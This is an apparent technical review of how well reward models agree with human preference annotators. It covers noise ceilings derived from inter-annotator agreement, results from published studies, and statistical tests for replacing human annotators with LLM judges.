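People can also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets: MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses, unless every preference was slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, 24% diverged and kappa was 0.389.

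The researchers then assigned causes to samples of the diverging pairs. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
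| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Hallucinations and other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators comes from individual preferences rather than error. In one example, two responses answered whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53, and an annotator could prefer either without making a mistake.

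That conclusion is plausible, but the method probably favours it. A careless vote on the necklace question would look like a preference about length, and distinguishing the two would require repeated votes from the same person. Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences also removes many near-equal responses.

What a ceiling means depends on why annotators disagree. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that treating variation in labels as noise assumes a single truth. If annotators make random mistakes, a model below the ceiling is failing to recover what they meant, but if they disagree about refusals, a model at the ceiling has learned to side with the majority every time. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models tend to favor one response even when annotators disagree. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined scores separated the two responses by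 an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 points when they diverged. A wide gap between two scores is therefore weak evidence that people would agree about the pair.

### The ceiling when every pair is equally hard

Start with the simplest model of disagreement. Each pair has a latent answer, the response that most people would choose if enough of them voted. Each annotator matches it with the same probability r, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both match it or both miss it, so their agreement A is

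A = r² + (1 − r)².

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives 2A − 1 = (2r − 1)², and therefore

r = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If the agreement rate A between annotators is 0.73, then the probability r that an annotator is right is (1 + √0.46)/2, or about 0.84. A perfect reward model, one that always gives the latent answer, would match a single annotator whenever that annotator was right, so its accuracy would be 84%. This is eleven points above the agreement between two annotators, which is lower because both of them make errors.

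| Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling if all pairs are equally hard |
|---|---|
| 60% | 72% |
| 65% | 77% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 86% | 92% |

By this formula, the clearer instructions in Multimodal RewardBench raised the ceiling on correctness judgements from about 85% to 91%.

### When some pairs are harder than others

Some pairs are harder to judge than others, as the 11–11 and 22–0 votes show. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern by asking two language models to judge each pair ten times. Human annotators agreed on 66% of the pairs where the language models were least consistent and on 79% of those where they were most consistent.

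Let p be the share of people who prefer the more popular response in a given pair, and let d = 2p − 1. An even split has a d of 0 and a unanimous pair has a d of 1. The best any model can do is pick the popular response every time, which matches a random annotator on a share p of votes. If C is this best accuracy averaged over all pairs, then

- 2A − 1 = the mean of d²
- 2C − 1 = the mean of d.

Since d is between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so C is at least A. The mean of d also can't exceed the square root of the mean of d², so C is at most the r from the equal-difficulty formula. The ceiling therefore satisfies

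A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Three sets of pairs with the same 73% agreement can have very different ceilings.

| How people's preferences split | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 84 to 16 on every pair | 73% | 84% |
| 95 to 5 on half the pairs, 67 to 33 on the rest | 73% | 81% |
| Unanimous on 46% of pairs, even on the rest | 73% | 73% |

Human agreement equals the ceiling only in the last case, when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. A model gains nothing there from knowing which response is more popular, because either everyone agrees or neither response is more popular. In all other cases, human agreement understates what a model could achieve.

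The 2016 Twitter study treated agreement between annotators as an approximate upper limit on a classifier's performance, and the idea is still common. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed in simulations that a model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. They add that many real systems had already done so.

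#### Narrowing the range

Three votes per pair are not enough to locate the ceiling within this range. With two options, the share of pairs on which all three annotators agree is always (3A − 1)/2, however difficulty varies, so it gives no information beyond A. A fourth vote helps, but the difference it reveals is small enough that detecting it takes thousands of pairs. If A is 0.73, four annotators will be unanimous on 50% of pairs when all pairs are equally hard, and on 53% when annotators either always agree on a pair or are equally likely to choose either option.

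The summarisation data give another estimate of the ceiling. Gooding and Mansoor report that taking the majority of three annotators can raise agreement from 72% to 77%. If the 77% is agreement between the majority and a fourth person, we would expect 78% if all pairs were equally hard, and 72% if annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The reported figure is much closer to 78%. It implies a mean d⁴ of about 0.24, where d is the difference between the shares of annotators preferring each summary. Hölder's inequality then puts the ceiling between roughly 80% and 83%. The published rates are rounded, so this range is approximate.

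All these ceilings apply to a model that gives one answer per pair for all annotators. A model given each annotator's identity and preferences could in principle do better.

### Why a model can beat human agreement without being superhuman

Now let a reward model match the latent answer with probability r_model, and suppose that its errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors. The model and an annotator agree when both are right or both are wrong:

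A_model = r_model × r + (1 − r_model)(1 − r).

Doubling and subtracting 1 again gives

2A_model − 1 = (2r_model − 1)(2r − 1).

On balanced pairs, the left side is Cohen's kappa between the model and the annotator. By the same reasoning, kappa between two annotators is (2r − 1)². The model therefore agrees with annotators more than they agree with each other whenever r_model is greater than r.

If annotators match the latent answer on 84% of pairs and a model matches it on 90%, the annotators agree with one another 73% of the time and with the model 77% of the time. The model does better than a single annotator because it makes fewer idiosyncratic errors, but it still contradicts the latent answer on one pair in ten. The majority vote of three annotators would match a fourth on 79% of pairs, so a small panel would do better than the model.

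For the same reason, a model could in principle score higher than a typical person. Zhu and colleagues compare their models with a "single-rater ceiling" of 0.741, but this figure measures how well one designer matches the panel and is not an upper limit.

The product rule also shows how much an accuracy estimate depends on the reference label. In RMB, GPT-4's labels matched people's on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs, while annotators agreed with one another on 70% and 86%. If GPT-4 was compared with individual annotators, it matched the latent answer on about 90% of helpfulness pairs, against 82% for a typical annotator. If it was compared with the majority vote of three annotators, the estimate falls to 81%, about level with a typical annotator, because the vote has already removed most individual errors.

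The rule holds exactly when all pairs are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, a model loses little accuracy if it makes most of its mistakes on pairs that split annotators almost evenly, because almost half of the annotators make the same choice as the model on those pairs.

### Errors that models and people share

The formulas fail when a model and its annotators make mistakes on the same pairs. Suppose the better response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. Annotators like long answers, so they choose the better response in 95% of the pairs where it is longer but only 35% of the pairs where it is shorter. A reward model has learned the same bias and has the same error rates.

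| | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators choose the better response | 95% | 35% | 65% |
| Reward model chooses the better response | 95% | 35% | 65% |
| Two annotators agree | 90.5% | 54.5% | 72.5% |
| Model and annotator agree | 90.5% | 54.5% | 72.5% |

The equal-difficulty formula converts 72.5% agreement into an r of about 84% for the annotators, and the product rule also gives the model 84%. But the annotators and the model are each right on 65% of pairs. When the shorter response is better, most annotators prefer the longer one, so the formulas treat the wrong response as the latent answer on those pairs.

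*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives a weaker limit that avoids this problem. It requires only that an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right. Two annotators of average accuracy r are then both right at least r² of the time, and they agree whenever both are right. So r² can't exceed A, and for a large panel the average annotator's true accuracy is at most √A. In the example, that limit is 85%, which is correct but far above 65%. There is no matching lower limit, because people can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

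A model may also learn the habits of the people who later test it, for instance when the same annotators supply both the training and the test labels. Its agreement with them can then exceed the ceiling for people in general. If annotators agree with one another on 70% of pairs and a model matches them on 85%, the product rule gives the model an accuracy of 105%. An impossible estimate is a sign that the errors aren't independent or that the two rates describe different pairs. When the model shares fewer of the annotators' habits, the estimate is still too high but looks plausible.

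### TripScore's adjustment for three categories

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of correction to a published result. TripScore grades travel itineraries using fixed rules and language-model ratings, weighted to fit the preferences of travel experts. For each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries, three of the 203 experts each chose the first, the second or neither. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.69% of the time, and TripScore agreed with the experts 60.29% of the time.

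With K categories, annotators can also agree by making the same wrong choice out of K − 1. If all wrong choices are equally likely,

A = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1).

For K = 3 and A = 0.7169, r is 0.839. The matching formula for a model is

A_model = r_model × r + (1 − r_model)(1 − r) / (K − 1).

Substituting 0.6029 and 0.839 gives an r_model of 0.689. Qu and colleagues therefore report a noise-adjusted agreement of about 68.9%, which they describe as 82.1% of the human reliability ceiling (0.689/0.839 = 0.821).

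This adjustment assumes that all experts are equally reliable, that all pairs are equally hard, and that the model's errors are unrelated to the experts'. It also assumes that an expert who errs is as likely to say "neither" as to pick the worse itinerary.

As a check, Qu and colleagues use r to predict how often all three experts should agree. They predict about 59%, and the observed rate was 59.0%. But this check would pass under almost any pattern of difficulty, because with pairwise agreement at 71.69%, the three-way rate must be 57.5% plus half the share of pairs on which the experts gave three different answers. That share was only about 3%.

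A more serious problem is that Qu and colleagues computed the 60.29% against the majority vote of three experts, not against single three-way votes, and left out pairs without a clear winner. Under their own assumptions, at least two experts pick the better itinerary on 93.1% of pairs and at least two pick the worse one on 1.8%. The remaining majority labels are therefore about 98% accurate, and correcting for their errors raises TripScore's agreement from 60.3% to about 61%, not 69%. The correction would be larger if many pairs were close to evenly split, because a majority of three would then be less reliable.

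The 82.1% is also easy to misread, because a coin toss between the two itineraries would be right half the time, which is already about 60% of 0.839. The 0.839 is the estimated reliability of a typical expert, and a better model could exceed it.

### What happens when only unanimous pairs remain

Benchmark builders often deal with disagreement by keeping only the pairs on which everyone agreed. This gives cleaner labels, but it also removes the hard pairs, so the same model scores higher.

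In the earlier example, people split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 67 to 33 on the rest. A reward model picks the popular response on 98% of the easy pairs and 70% of the hard ones. Three annotators vote on each pair, and the evaluator keeps only the pairs with unanimous votes.

| | All pairs, single votes | Unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that are easy | 50% | 72% |
| Model's agreement with the label | 75% | 89% |
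| Another annotator's agreement with the label | 73% | 86% |

The filter raises the model's score by 14 points and the human score by 13. The model leads by only two or three points when both are scored on the same set, but by 16 if its 89% on filtered pairs is compared with the 73% agreement between annotators on unfiltered pairs. A fair test needs another annotator to judge the same filtered pairs.

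Zhou and colleagues built such a filtered set, which they called a golden set, to check the GPT-4 scoring method behind RMB's labels. It contains only comparisons on which all three annotators made the same choice.

| | Random sample of RMB pairs | Golden set |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Harmlessness | 78.0% | 97.6% |

The golden set came from a different sample of prompts, so the filter may not account for the whole increase. The equal-difficulty model gives a rough estimate of the effect of cleaner labels alone. On helpfulness, it predicts 80% to 89%, depending on whether the original comparison was with individuals or a majority, and the actual result falls in that range. On harmlessness, it predicts only 79% to 83%, so the remaining 15 points or so of the increase must come from easier pairs, a different mix of prompts or both. If the annotators agreed at their usual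 rates, the filter would have removed about 45% of helpfulness pairs and 21% of harmlessness pairs, and the golden-set scores exclude GPT-4's performance on those pairs.

Filtering can even make random choices look like agreement. The speech study reports a "human ceiling" of 76.4% for the commercial systems, which is the share of listeners who sided with the majority on pairs with a clear majority. If 15 listeners chose between clips by tossing coins, and an evaluator kept only the pairs on which at least 11 of them chose the same clip, an average of 76% of listeners would be in the majority on those pairs.

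## How well have reward models matched human rankers in published tests?

A reward model usually matches one person's choice about as often as another person does, in tests that report both figures. On ordinary pairs of responses, that is 60% to 75% of the time, where a coin toss would score 50%. The average depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. One reward model for Meta's chatbot Llama 2-Chat agreed with annotators on 94% of the pairs they found clear-cut and 55% of those they found nearly equal. Accuracy also tends to fall when the annotators, the subject or the source of the responses changes.

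### Summaries of Reddit posts and news

OpenAI's early work on summarisation is unusually complete because it reports both how often humans agreed with each other and how often reward models agreed with humans on the same kinds of pairs. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired annotators to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The annotators marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the agreement rates count only which summary they preferred and exclude pairs where the annotator had no preference.

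The table covers the larger of the two final reward models, which had 6.7 billion parameters. Both summaries in a pair came from the same language model, so the reward model couldn't score well just by recognising which language model was better. The margins are standard errors.

| Source of the summaries | Two annotators agree | Reward model and annotator agree | Length and annotator agree |
|---|---|---|---|
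| 1.3B model, Reddit | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 54.4% ± 1.3 |
| 6.7B model, Reddit | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 56.9% ± 0.6 |
| 6.7B model after RLHF, Reddit | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 55.8% ± 2.2 |
| 6.7B model, news | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 66.5% ± 1.3 | 62.4% ± 1.4 |

The reward model stayed close to human agreement throughout, and no gap between the two is larger than its standard error. The reward model's agreement fell from 69.7% to 62.3% on summaries from the RLHF model, a drop of about three standard errors, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. Those summaries may be harder to tell apart, or the reward model may be less reliable on text optimised for its own scores. Human agreement of 60.4%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 72%, is too imprecise to distinguish between these explanations.

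The reward model's 66.5% agreement on news is only a modest improvement on always picking the longer summary, which gives 62.4% and so gets three quarters of the way from chance to the model's score. The model had trained only on Reddit summaries, so its result still suggests that its training carried over to a new subject. The paper's main text also gives 62.4% as the smaller reward model's agreement on news, but its table has 64.8%. The figure in the text was probably copied from the table's length column by mistake.

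#### Annotators, majorities and researchers as the reference

The choice of reference label affected agreement as much as the size of the reward model did. On summaries from the 1.3B model, the larger reward model agreed with single annotators 70.8% of the time, with the annotators' majority 72.5% of the time and with OpenAI's researchers 78.0% of the time. The smaller reward model's rates were 65.8%, 71.0% and 72.2%, respectively.

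The researchers agreed with one another only 73.4% of the time, almost five points below the larger reward model's rate. That difference is uncertain because both rates have standard errors of about four points and may not describe the same pairs. Annotators agreed with researchers 77.7% of the time, more than either group agreed internally. If people vote independently, 2A − 1 within a group is again the mean of d², where d is the gap between the shares preferring each summary. Between groups, it is the mean of the product of the two groups' gaps, with the product counted as negative where the groups prefer different summaries.

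By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the between-group value can't exceed the square root of the product of the two within-group values, which is √(0.372 × 0.468) = 0.417, or 71% agreement. Sampling error might explain why the reported agreement is above this limit, but more likely the rates come from partly different pairs.

The majority of a group of annotators matched another annotator's choice 74.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the reward model. Three-annotator majorities agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, measured only on the part of the training data with enough shared comparisons. The earlier estimate of an 80% to 83% ceiling for this dataset treated that 77% as agreement with a fourth annotator, so it holds only if researchers vote like annotators and those comparisons are typical.

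#### Small edits and length

Stiennon's team also asked annotators to improve existing summaries with small edits, and had other annotators compare the two versions. The table shows how often each preferred the edited version. The paper's main text reports slightly different rates.

| Effect of the edit | 6.7B reward model | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Made the summary shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
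| All edits | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The overall rates are close mainly because about three quarters of the edits, as calculated from the averages, made the summary longer. If half the edits had shortened it, the reward model would have scored about 78% and the annotators 82%. A test set with many good short responses would therefore make this reward model look worse.

Doubling the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend for data continued, gaining five points from data alone would take about 23 times as many comparisons.

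### Annotators the model hasn't seen

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well InstructGPT's reward models worked for annotators whose rankings they hadn't been trained on. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings from four, and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group.

The reward models matched the annotators whose rankings they were trained on 72.4% of the time (standard error 0.4) and new annotators 69.6% of the time (0.9). The drop of 2.8 points is small, but nearly three times its standard error. Annotators on the training team agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, about as often as the reward models agreed with them.

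If all pairs were equally hard and errors were independent, agreement of 72.6% would mean that a typical annotator gives the latent answer on 84% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, the reward models' accuracy would be 83% when estimated from familiar annotators and 79% when estimated from new ones. The lower estimate is more useful to anyone planning to use the models with other people, because it reflects less of what the models learned about particular annotators.

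The paper also reports that "held-out" annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, but that figure isn't the right comparison for 69.6% because it comes from a second team, hired from the same suppliers without a screening test, that produced no training data. The 69.6% comes from rotating groups within the original team. Everyone on that team had passed the same screening and worked closely with the same researchers, so the drop could well be larger for people from a different background.

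### Clear preferences and near-ties

For Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, Meta trained one reward model on helpfulness and another on safety. Its annotators chose the better of two responses and graded how much better it was. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotations as test data and reported how accuracy changed with the strength of the preference.

| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
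|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

People's choices on the pairs where the reward model scored 94.3% must have been highly predictable, because no model can score above the noise ceiling except by luck. The 55.3% on near-ties is harder to interpret, since people may have had no shared preference on those pairs, or they may have had one that the reward model missed.

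These grades measure how strongly one annotator preferred a response, not how often several annotators agreed. Meta notes that annotators also agreed more often when responses were more distinct, but doesn't report agreement rates alongside the accuracies. A link between accuracy and human agreement is therefore plausible here, but the evidence is less direct than in the summary data.

The average depends on how many pairs received each grade. The safety model averaged 64.5%, below its 65.7% on pairs graded "slightly better", so at most 44% of the safety pairs had one of the top two grades. If every pair had one of those two grades, the model would have scored between 76% and 94%. A developer could raise a reward model's reported accuracy by 12 points or more just by testing it on clearer pairs.

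Meta argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chatbot. That makes sense if the main aim is to avoid bad responses. But an evaluator comparing two good systems will see many near-ties, and this reward model is only slightly more accurate than chance on those.

#### Changing the subject and the responses

On helpfulness pairs with a clear winner, the safety model scored 64.6% and the helpfulness model scored 80.7%. Meta suggests that the two goals conflict, since safety sometimes requires refusing a request that a helpful response would fulfil. The helpfulness model did much better on the other model's task, scoring 89.9% on safety pairs with a clear winner.

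The reward model from Open Assistant, a public chatbot project, matched 71.7% of human choices in OpenAI's older summary comparisons but only 53.8% on Meta's helpfulness pairs and 53.4% on its safety pairs. GPT-4, used as an LLM judge, scored 58.6% and 58.1% on Meta's two sets. The highest achievable agreement may also have been lower on Meta's pairs, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that these models had become less capable.

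Meta's helpfulness model scored 75.5% on OpenAI's summary comparisons, while annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time in that project's training data. A model can exceed the agreement rate between annotators without superhuman judgement, because it can make fewer idiosyncratic errors than a person. The two rates may also cover different pairs of summaries, and Meta trained its model partly on public preference datasets.

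### When GPT-4 supplies the labels

High accuracy on a preference benchmark doesn't always mean high agreement with people. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested ten reward models on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons of chatbot responses. They ignored the original labels, asked GPT-4 four times which response was better, and kept pairs on which at least three of the four verdicts matched. They also removed pairs with toxic chosen responses and pairs with empty or identical responses.

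In the main test set, GPT-4 agreed with the original human choice on 3,475 of the 4,851 retained pairs and reversed it on 1,376. If the new labels follow GPT-4, as the relabelling procedure implies, a model that reproduced every original human choice would score 71.6%. Starling-34B, the best reward model in the test, scored 80.2%. Its score is therefore a better measure of agreement with GPT-4 than with the original annotators. Starling's developers also used AI feedback, which may have raised the model's score.

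On a smaller set of helpfulness comparisons from later versions of Anthropic's chatbot, GPT-4 reversed 45% of the retained human choices. Many of these reversals may have corrected careless labels, but in others people could have legitimately preferred the response GPT-4 rejected. New votes from several people would help to tell these cases apart.

Some of the other reward models scored below 50%. Liu's team concludes that signals from such models are very unreliable or even meaningless. But Beaver-7B scored 25.4% on 2,245 helpfulness pairs, which is far too low to be explained by random guessing. Its scores contain information about the labels but tend to rank the pairs backwards, so reversing them could give an accuracy of nearly 75%. The same paper lists Beaver-7B at 87.4% on RewardBench's chat section and 29.6% on its safety section, roughly the opposite of its pattern on HH-RLHF. The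 two tests may have used different versions of the model or opposite signs for its scores.

#### The comparison with human scores

Liu and colleagues also compared reward models with people more directly, by having three postgraduates score responses from a language model trained with RLHF. They divided each test set into five groups and plotted the average human score in each group against the average reward score. Starling-34B's averages matched the human pattern reasonably well, while those of GPT-J, an older and smaller reward model, matched it poorly. GPT-J's accuracy on the main test set was 66.5%, so a reward model can be well above chance on pairs and still be a poor guide to average quality.

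The plots are better evidence for the warning about GPT-J than for a precise estimate for either model. If the groups are random, averaging doesn't change the expected correlation much, but it leaves only five points per test set. Two unrelated sets of five normally distributed averages would have a correlation above 0.8 or below −0.8 about one time in ten. Correlations over the individual responses, with confidence intervals, would be more informative.

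### Responses that divide people

Studying disagreement directly requires many votes on the same item. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgements on each of 1,250 items, or 31,250 in total. Each item was either a single response to rate or a pair of responses to compare, all written for open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time.

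With 25 votes, researchers can usually distinguish an evenly split population from one that prefers a response by four to one. Jiang's team measured the spread of votes on each pair with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

where p_k is the share of annotators who chose option k. With two options, entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for a 20–5 split and almost 1 for a 13–12 split.

They found that reward models and LLM judges matched human ratings less well on responses that divided annotators, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. They argue that current training methods assume a single standard of quality and so fail to reward responses that appeal strongly to some people but not others. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent these differences between people, however accurate it is.

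Correlation can also fall for a purely statistical reason. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's scores equal those ratings plus independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between scores and ratings is 1/√2, or 0.71. On a subset of similar responses whose ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation is 0.3/√(0.09 + 1), or 0.29. It falls because the ratings vary less, while the model's errors are as large as before.

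The researchers could check for this by using separate data to fit a line that converts reward scores to the human rating scale, then comparing the average prediction error on disputed and undisputed items. A larger error on disputed items would be evidence that the reward model really is worse there. They would also have to allow for sampling error in the human averages, which is larger when annotators disagree.

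### Have newer reward models done better?

Recent scores for agreement with human choices are only a little higher than those from 2020. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the human choice in 75.4% of untied pairs on open-source prompts in *CHEEMS* (2025), and the proprietary reward model in *DualEval* (2026) did so in 75.3% of 891 untied pairs.

Reward models may have improved more than their scores have. Chatbots now write better responses, so choosing between two of them may be harder, and 75% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it used to be. To measure progress, researchers would need to run old and new reward models on the same recent pairs and have several people judge each pair. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench compare many models on the same items, but they mostly label responses by correctness, so their results don't measure progress in matching human rankers.

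### The results side by side

The table includes only the tests described in this section. A dash means the study's main results don't include a figure. An asterisk marks a baseline that follows from the scoring rule but isn't given beside the result in the study. For the summary tests, the number of judgements is estimated from the standard errors, assuming the judgements are independent.

| Test | Who supplied the reference | Items | Scoring rule | Chance baseline | Human–human result | Model result |
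|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries from the 6.7B model | Hired annotators | About 1,700 judgements | Pairwise agreement, excluding indifference | 50% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, news summaries | Hired annotators | About 1,300 judgements | Pairwise agreement, excluding indifference | 50% | 66.9% | 66.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, new annotators | Contractors outside the training groups | — | Pairwise accuracy | 50%* | 72.6% for the whole training team | 69.6% |
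| Llama 2 helpfulness model | Meta's annotators | 1,000 pairs per batch | Pairwise accuracy | 50%* | — | 63.2%, from 54.7% on near-ties to 80.7% on clear pairs |
| Llama 2 safety model | Meta's annotators | 1,000 pairs per batch | Pairwise accuracy | 50%* | — | 64.5%, from 55.3% on near-ties to 94.3% on clear pairs |
| Liu and colleagues, cleaned HH-RLHF | GPT-4, relabelling human comparisons | 4,851 pairs | Pairwise accuracy | 50% | — | GPT-J 66.5%, Starling-34B 80.2% |
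| Liu and colleagues, scored responses | Three postgraduates | — | Plot of average scores in five groups per test set | Correlation of 0* | — | GPT-J poor, Starling-34B reasonable |
| Jiang and colleagues, open-ended requests | 25 annotators per item | 1,250 items, including ratings and pairs | Match between model scores and human ratings | Correlation of 0* | Entropy of the votes on each pair | Weaker match on disputed responses |

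## Does matching human agreement justify replacing human annotators?

A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another has met the standard set by the people it would replace. But that standard can be very low, and a small sample may not be enough to show that the model has met it. Researchers have developed statistical tests for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, mostly for LLM judges, and much of the reasoning behind them also applies to reward models.

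### When people barely agree

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, wanted GPT-4 to compare texts that differently trained language models had written about the Hong Kong democracy protests. The better text in each pair was the one that would make readers more supportive of US backing for Hong Kong. To check GPT-4's choices, they had 30 people judge 200 of these pairs. Each person judged 20, so a pair received three votes on average.

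| Comparison | Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement if labels are balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.170 | 58.5% |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.219 | 61.0% |
| The human majority and GPT-4 | 0.192 | 59.6% |

Lin and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable surrogate for human annotators. Comparing it with human annotators made sense because the alternative was to hire more of them. They also planned to use GPT-4 only to calculate win rates between training methods over 2,000 prompts, where random errors shrink a difference but don't reverse it.

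The sample is too small to rank GPT-4 against a typical person. If the 200 pairs are independent, the standard error is about 0.05 for the first two kappas and about 0.07 for the third, which uses only one comparison per pair. GPT-4's lead over a typical person is 0.049, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.14. The interval should probably be wider, since each annotator's habits affect 20 votes. GPT-4's choices were still related to people's, because the kappa of 0.219 is more than four standard errors above zero.

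The three kappas also suggest that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than chance only when people were unanimous. If every pair had exactly three votes and the labels were balanced, people were unanimous on about 38% of pairs, and GPT-4 sided with them on about 81% of those. On the other 62%, it sided with the two-person majority only 47% of the time. Many of these pairs may not have had a better text, since all the texts came from versions of one small language model, and Lin and colleagues expected their training to change it only slightly.

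GPT-4 may well have been as good a judge as the human annotators, but all three annotators agreed on only 38% of pairs, and they would have agreed on 25% by tossing coins.

### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

A small sample makes it easy to find no significant difference between a model and a person, so that finding is weak evidence that the model is good enough. In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator instead decides in advance how much worse than a person the model may be, and starts by assuming it is worse than that. The model passes only if there is enough data to reject this assumption, so it fails if the sample is too small.

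The margin often decides the result. In the Hong Kong comparison, GPT-4 would have passed with a margin of 0.05 on kappa but failed with a margin of 0.02, because the lower end of the interval for its lead over people is about −0.04. Lin and colleagues set no margin, and anyone who chose one after seeing the results would also be choosing whether GPT-4 passed.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

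Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a non-inferiority test that compares a model with each annotator in turn. For labels in categories, it has five steps:

1. Hold out one annotator.
2. On each item, find the share of the remaining annotators whose label the model matches, and do the same for the held-out person.
3. Count how often the model scores at least as high as the person, and how often the person scores at least as high as the model. Ties count for both.
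4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and accept the model if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin represents the time and money the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They recommend at least three annotators and say 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

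Suppose three annotators and a model each choose one response from each of 100 pairs. When we hold out annotator 1, the model matches the other two annotators better on 12 pairs, annotator 1 matches them better on 15, and the two tie on 73. The model therefore does at least as well as annotator 1 on 85% of pairs, and annotator 1 does at least as well as the model on 88%. The difference is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.052. The model beats this annotator with a margin of 0.2 (p = 0.001) but not with a margin of 0.1 (p = 0.09). The same data could thus justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker, because experts cost more and the evaluator accepts a larger margin to avoid paying them.

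Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. On nine, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority label there on 68% of items, the best result of the six LLMs, but with the basic prompt it didn't beat any of the three experts, even with a margin of 0.2.

Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people on MT-Bench slightly more often than people agreed with one another. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and different sets of votes. A model can also have a fairly high agreement rate and still fail a test of whether it can replace human annotators.

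### Swapping one label in a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test requires each annotator to label a reasonable number of items, at least 30 for the standard version. Lin and colleagues' annotators judged 20 each. Many preference datasets don't even record who gave each label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, developed a version that works without this information. It measures how a panel's agreement changes when a model's label replaces one person's:

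1. Draw a random sample of items with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. For each item, draw k human labels, usually three, and compute the agreement over all items, R_h.
3. Replace one of the k labels on each item with the model's label and compute the new agreement, R_m.
4. Compute R_m − R_h + c(k_c/k)(1 − R_h).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

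The usual measure of agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha. The last term in step 4 is the margin, which is proportional to the disagreement among people, 1 − R_h, so the test allows a larger drop in agreement on subjective tasks. The constant c is the largest acceptable relative increase in disagreement, 0.1 (10%) by default. If three people have an alpha of 0.46, the margin is 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054, and the panel's alpha may fall to about 0.41.

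The factor k_c/k adjusts for the panel size k, where k_c is the panel size at which the evaluator chose c. Changing one label out of ten affects agreement much less than changing one out of three, so a fixed margin would become easier to meet as the panel grew.

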